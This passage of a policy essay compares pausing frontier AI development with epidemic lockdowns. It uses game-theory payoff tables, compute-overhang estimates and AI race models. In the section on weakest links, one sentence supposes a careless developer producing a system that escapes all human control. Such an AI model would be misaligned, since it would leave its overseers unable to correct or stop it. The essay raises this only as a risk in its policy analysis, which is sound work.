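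### Independent invention and hidden work

Every infection comes from another infection, so a town can keep a disease out by keeping out the people who carry it. In 1918 some Alaskan towns stopped travellers on the trails and had no influenza deaths in the first wave, however severe the epidemic was elsewhere. Isolation can't reliably keep out a technology, because a laboratory can develop it without any contact with its first inventor.

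Copying speeds this up but is not necessary. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that if new methods are easy to replicate, other laboratories will soon match a breakthrough. Even if they are hard to replicate, a capable rival may find a method of its own. The ChinaTalk estimate mentioned earlier suggests that cutting Chinese developers off from American work would roughly double their lag but would not stop them. With that cutoff, a country that had paused would still be exposed to the effects of AI developed elsewhere.

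Secret laboratories are also harder to count than infections. Health services missed most infections early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but an outbreak has many cases, so they can miss most of them and still notice it. If there is only one secret laboratory, an inspector with a one-in-ten chance of finding it will probably miss it. A developer, unlike a virus, can also deliberately avoid detection by moving its staff, renaming a project or delaying an announcement.

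In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed lag. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for either firm to trust a slowdown. Such lags occur in practice; Anthropic's Mythos model existed for about four months before the company released it.

Frontier AI is much easier to control than a virus in one respect, because only a handful of companies in two countries build the most capable models, whereas almost anyone can spread an epidemic. A rule for those companies would initially cover nearly all the work that matters, which no lockdown could do. Coverage would shrink as better methods allowed smaller developers to reach the same level. With so few developers, a single refusal also leaves a large gap, so a government can't ignore a refusal by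 one of three leading laboratories, even though it can tolerate some people breaking a lockdown.

### Overhang

Chips keep improving during a pause, and companies keep installing them. When the pause ends, developers can train much larger models, and AI may advance faster than it did before the pause until they have used up the extra capacity. People in the AI debate call this extra capacity an overhang. Epidemic cases also rebound after a lockdown, but they usually grow no faster than they did before it.

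Gan's equations show how large the effect might be. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A laboratory that halves the share of its computing power devoted to capability research therefore reaches the final milestone in 22.1 months instead of 18, and not in 36. The same equations give these results for a complete pause of 12 months:

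| Start of the pause | Final milestone | Delay gained | Work after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 18 | none | none |
| At the beginning | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months instead of 18 |
| In month 15, about halfway in capability | Month 28.6 | 10.6 months | 1.6 months instead of 3 |

The early pause loses more than half its length to overhang. The late one loses little, but the second half of the capability scale then takes only about seven weeks. Critics of pausing fear such rapid progress. *Pause For Thought* explains that gradual progress lets developers find and fix problems in simpler systems, while a sudden jump could leave them with something far more powerful than anything they have studied. In Gan's model, the danger of training a better AI system depends on how much better it is and on what researchers know by then. Speed itself adds no danger in the model,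 which therefore leaves out part of what critics fear.

The size of the overhang is disputed. *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that resumes large training runs would continue at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. If it continued at the old rate, a year's pause would delay everything by a year. If it caught up completely, the pause would gain nothing lasting. The essay puts the likely outcome somewhere in between but leaves open where. Gan's model also gives a result in between, with a year's pause gaining 5 to 11 months depending on when it starts.

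Other technologies offer little support for a large effect. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for overhangs, cases in which progress stopped while its inputs improved and then caught up, and found none. In a later comment, its author reported that total naval tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the United States between the world wars, and perhaps for Italy, but for no other great power. The nuclear powers held more tests in 1962 than in 1958, which looks like a rebound, but a count of tests does not show whether designs caught up. So few technologies have had a real pause that the search is weak evidence either way. AI also depends on computing power more directly than most technologies depend on any single input.

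The length of the pause also matters. Large data centres take years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. During a six-month pause, companies would keep receiving chips they had already ordered. A pause of several years would give investors time to cancel projects, although demand for existing models might lead them to keep building.

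Limiting research on new methods would not solve the problem by itself. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements in training methods helped more when developers had more computing power. It treats this as moderate evidence that restricting methods without restricting chips would be ineffective. The gains from better methods and more chips also multiply. A laboratory that after a year had four times the computing power, and methods that needed a third as much of it, could do the equivalent of 12 times as much training.

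### Why rivalry matters most

Suppose two countries are developing a dangerous technology, and each expects to suffer harm of 10 if both continue. Each pause reduces the harm to each country by 5, but the country that pauses loses 3 by doing so. If only one country pauses, the other may also take 4 from it, for example by capturing its markets or gaining a military advantage over it. The table gives country A's total loss.

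| | A's loss without the rivalry gain | A's loss with the rivalry gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| A pauses, B continues | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| A continues, B pauses | 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Both continue | 10 | 10 |

Without the rivalry gain, A should pause whether or not B does. A loses 3 by pausing but prevents harm of 5, so its total loss is 3 instead of 5 if B pauses, and 8 instead of 10 if B continues. The same is true of B. Each would like the other to do more, but neither needs a treaty before it pauses.

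With the rivalry gain, A loses 7 by pausing. It loses 3 directly and another 4 by either handing B an advantage or forgoing one of its own. Pausing prevents a loss of only 5, so both countries continue and each loses 10, although each would lose only 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both countries already know that a joint pause would be better, so persuading them of this does not solve the problem. An agreement has to change the payoffs. It could do this by imposing a penalty of more than 2 for continuing, or by reducing the rivalry gain to below 2, for example by sharing the technology's benefits with the country that paused. If the total harm were above 14, each country would pause even if the other did not.

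Epidemics involve some rivalry too. Georgia attracted visitors when it reopened before other states, and European countries banned exports of medical equipment to each other in 2020. But an outbreak does not give a country a lasting advantage over its neighbours, and a lockdown mainly protects the people who live under it. A pause on AI has no such local benefit if the danger is the same everywhere.

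Gan's model separates the effect of commercial rivalry from the effect of each laboratory ignoring most of the harm to others. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if a common rule sets the pace. Removing the rivalry alone closes more than 90% of that gap, or 69% in a scenario where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Rivalry accounts for less of the gap if the other problem is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% in the main scenario and 44% in the other. The scenarios are invented, but the results suggest that a large part of the AI problem has no counterpart in an epidemic.

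In the model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. Sharing discoveries could therefore remove the reason to race, unlike the spread of infection, which makes an epidemic worse. Gan points out that real publication comes late and leaves things out. Publishing would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the technology.

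The earlier cases broadly fit. Biologists with little money at stake observed a voluntary moratorium in 1974, while the nuclear powers tested as much as they could before each halt. Homeland Security News Wire questions whether companies competing for large profits can restrain themselves as scientists have. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

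### When one holdout is enough

The example so far assumes that each country's pause removes half the harm. If a single developer can cause all of it, a pause by one country prevents nothing while the other continues. Without the rivalry gain, A then loses 10 if it continues, whatever B does. If A pauses, it loses 13 if B continues and 3 if B also pauses, so A should pause only if B does.

Oddly, this makes an agreement easier to keep. Even with the rivalry gain, a country that broke a joint pause would lose 6 instead of 3, because it would bring the whole harm back on itself. But A would lose 17 if it paused and B did not, so it needs to be fairly sure that B will pause. With the rivalry gain, A should pause if it thinks there is more than a 70% chance that B will, compared with 30% without the gain. Verification helps by making each side confident enough in the other to pause, which it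 already prefers to do if the other does.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on whoever does least. Barrett applies the idea to vaccination in *Global Disease Eradication*. A disease disappears from the world only if every country vaccinates enough people to eliminate it at home. Under some conditions, two outcomes are stable. Either every country controls the disease without eliminating it, or every country eliminates it and can then stop vaccinating. If elimination is worthwhile for each country once the others have done it, they need only agree to act together.

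Barrett's main result is that the last country with a disease may not have enough reason to eliminate it. Doing so would free the whole world from the disease, but the country counts only the benefit to itself. It also has less reason to act than the other countries had, because their immunity already lowers its risk of importing infections. Eradication may then require payments or enforcement, even though nobody wants the disease to survive. The last country still developing AI would have even less reason to stop, since it could take the lead.

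Smallpox eradication shows that a project can come close to failing even when its benefits far exceed its costs. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimates that the benefits were more than 400 times the costs. WHO's members approved the programme's first budget by only two votes, and donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during its first seven years.

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argue that controlling COVID-19 was also a weakest-link problem, and that agreeing to act together is harder than theory suggests. In the experiments they describe, each player chooses a number from 1 to 7. If everyone chooses 7, each earns 130. A player who chooses 7 earns only 10 if anyone else chooses 1, while choosing 1 always earns 70. Over repeated rounds, the lowest choice quickly falls to about 1. Even a small chance that somebody makes a mistake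 makes choosing 7 too risky. Groups do much better when they can exclude players, as countries did by closing their borders.

The weakest-link description fits eradication better than it fits lockdowns. In the simulations, careful governments with lax neighbours still had far fewer infections than governments that waited for their own cases, so outcomes did not depend only on the weakest policy. AI might resemble either. Ordinary misuse probably rises with the number of careless developers, so each one that stops would help, but a single careless developer might be enough to produce a system that escaped all human control. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* treats weakest links and mutual restraint in separate chapters, but an AI pause could involve both.

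### What makes developers race

Models of technology races add the choice of how carefully to work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A setting called enmity measures how much teams mind losing, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

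If ability and safety count equally, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows anyone's ability, including its own | All teams know everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

Less hostility greatly reduces the danger, and in these examples adding teams increases it. Information can also increase the danger, because teams that know a rival is close behind give up more safety to stay ahead. In the simulated epidemics, by contrast, governments that knew about their neighbours' cases did far better.

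Armstrong and colleagues' result also seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that transparency helps. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level once, so knowing about a rival can only change how hard a team competes. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so a firm that speeds up gives its rival a reason to do the same. Information about rivals is therefore most useful when firms have a slowdown to maintain. Without one, learning that a competitor is catching up may only make every firm hurry.

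In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race when the danger is low. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing no longer makes sense for them, and they can sustain a slower pace without government help. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour restraint. The firms act on the danger they perceive, so developers who underestimate it may race when they should not.

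*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with the same three ranges. Suppose each of two developers must be either always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe developer has less than about a 51% chance of losing all its winnings, both choose to be unsafe. If the chance is above about 92%, both choose to be safe. In between, each does best by matching the other. The experiment mainly found that falling behind drives people to take risks, which suggests that a pause that leaves one side far behind may also make that side more reckless.

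### How people in the AI debate have used COVID-19

Supporters of slowing AI often cite COVID-19 as proof that policy can change fast. Lockdowns seemed unthinkable in most democracies at the start of 2020, but most of Europe was under lockdown by the end of March. Some people in online discussions of AI risk conclude that governments should prepare a plan for a pause now, because opinion could change within weeks once the evidence became overwhelming.

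Another argument compares the lack of COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic with the current lack of tests for dangerous AI systems. At first, governments could not tell who was infected, so they told everyone to stay at home. Once they had tests and contact tracing, they could isolate far fewer people. On this view, developers cannot yet tell which AI systems are dangerous, so a general halt makes sense until they can. But virologists knew what a test had to detect and could expect to have one soon, while AI researchers still disagree about what would prove a model safe. A pause that waited for such a test might therefore last much longer than a lockdown.

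Governments acted quickly in 2020, but only once hospitals were filling up, which was late in the growth of the epidemic. Relying on a similar response to AI means hoping that the first disaster will be frightening enough to change policy but small enough to recover from.

Others see COVID-19 as a warning of backlash. They argue that many people came to resent the restrictions, that opponents have had years to organise, and that countries may be less willing to accept such measures now than in 2020. The 2025 pandemic treaty offers some support for this view, since it expressly gives WHO no power to require lockdowns, though governments might have insisted on that anyway. On this view, an AI pause that came too early, cost a lot and prevented no visible harm could make a later, more important pause impossible.

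Advocates of an early pause reply that practice makes the next attempt easier, as governments and companies learn what works. They add that a lockdown disrupted everyone's daily life, whereas most people would hardly notice if a few companies stopped training larger models. Both sides are guessing about public opinion. Whether a first pause helps a second probably depends on whether people think afterwards that it was fair and that it worked. It is hard to show that a pause worked when its aim was to prevent something.

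A pause that few people notice might also be hard to end. Lockdowns ended partly because millions of people wanted to return to normal life. In the 2023 debate, according to *Pause For Thought*, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause on AI could drag on, as other supposedly temporary moratoria had. It would then, he argued, either need ever harsher enforcement or collapse and release all the overhang at once.
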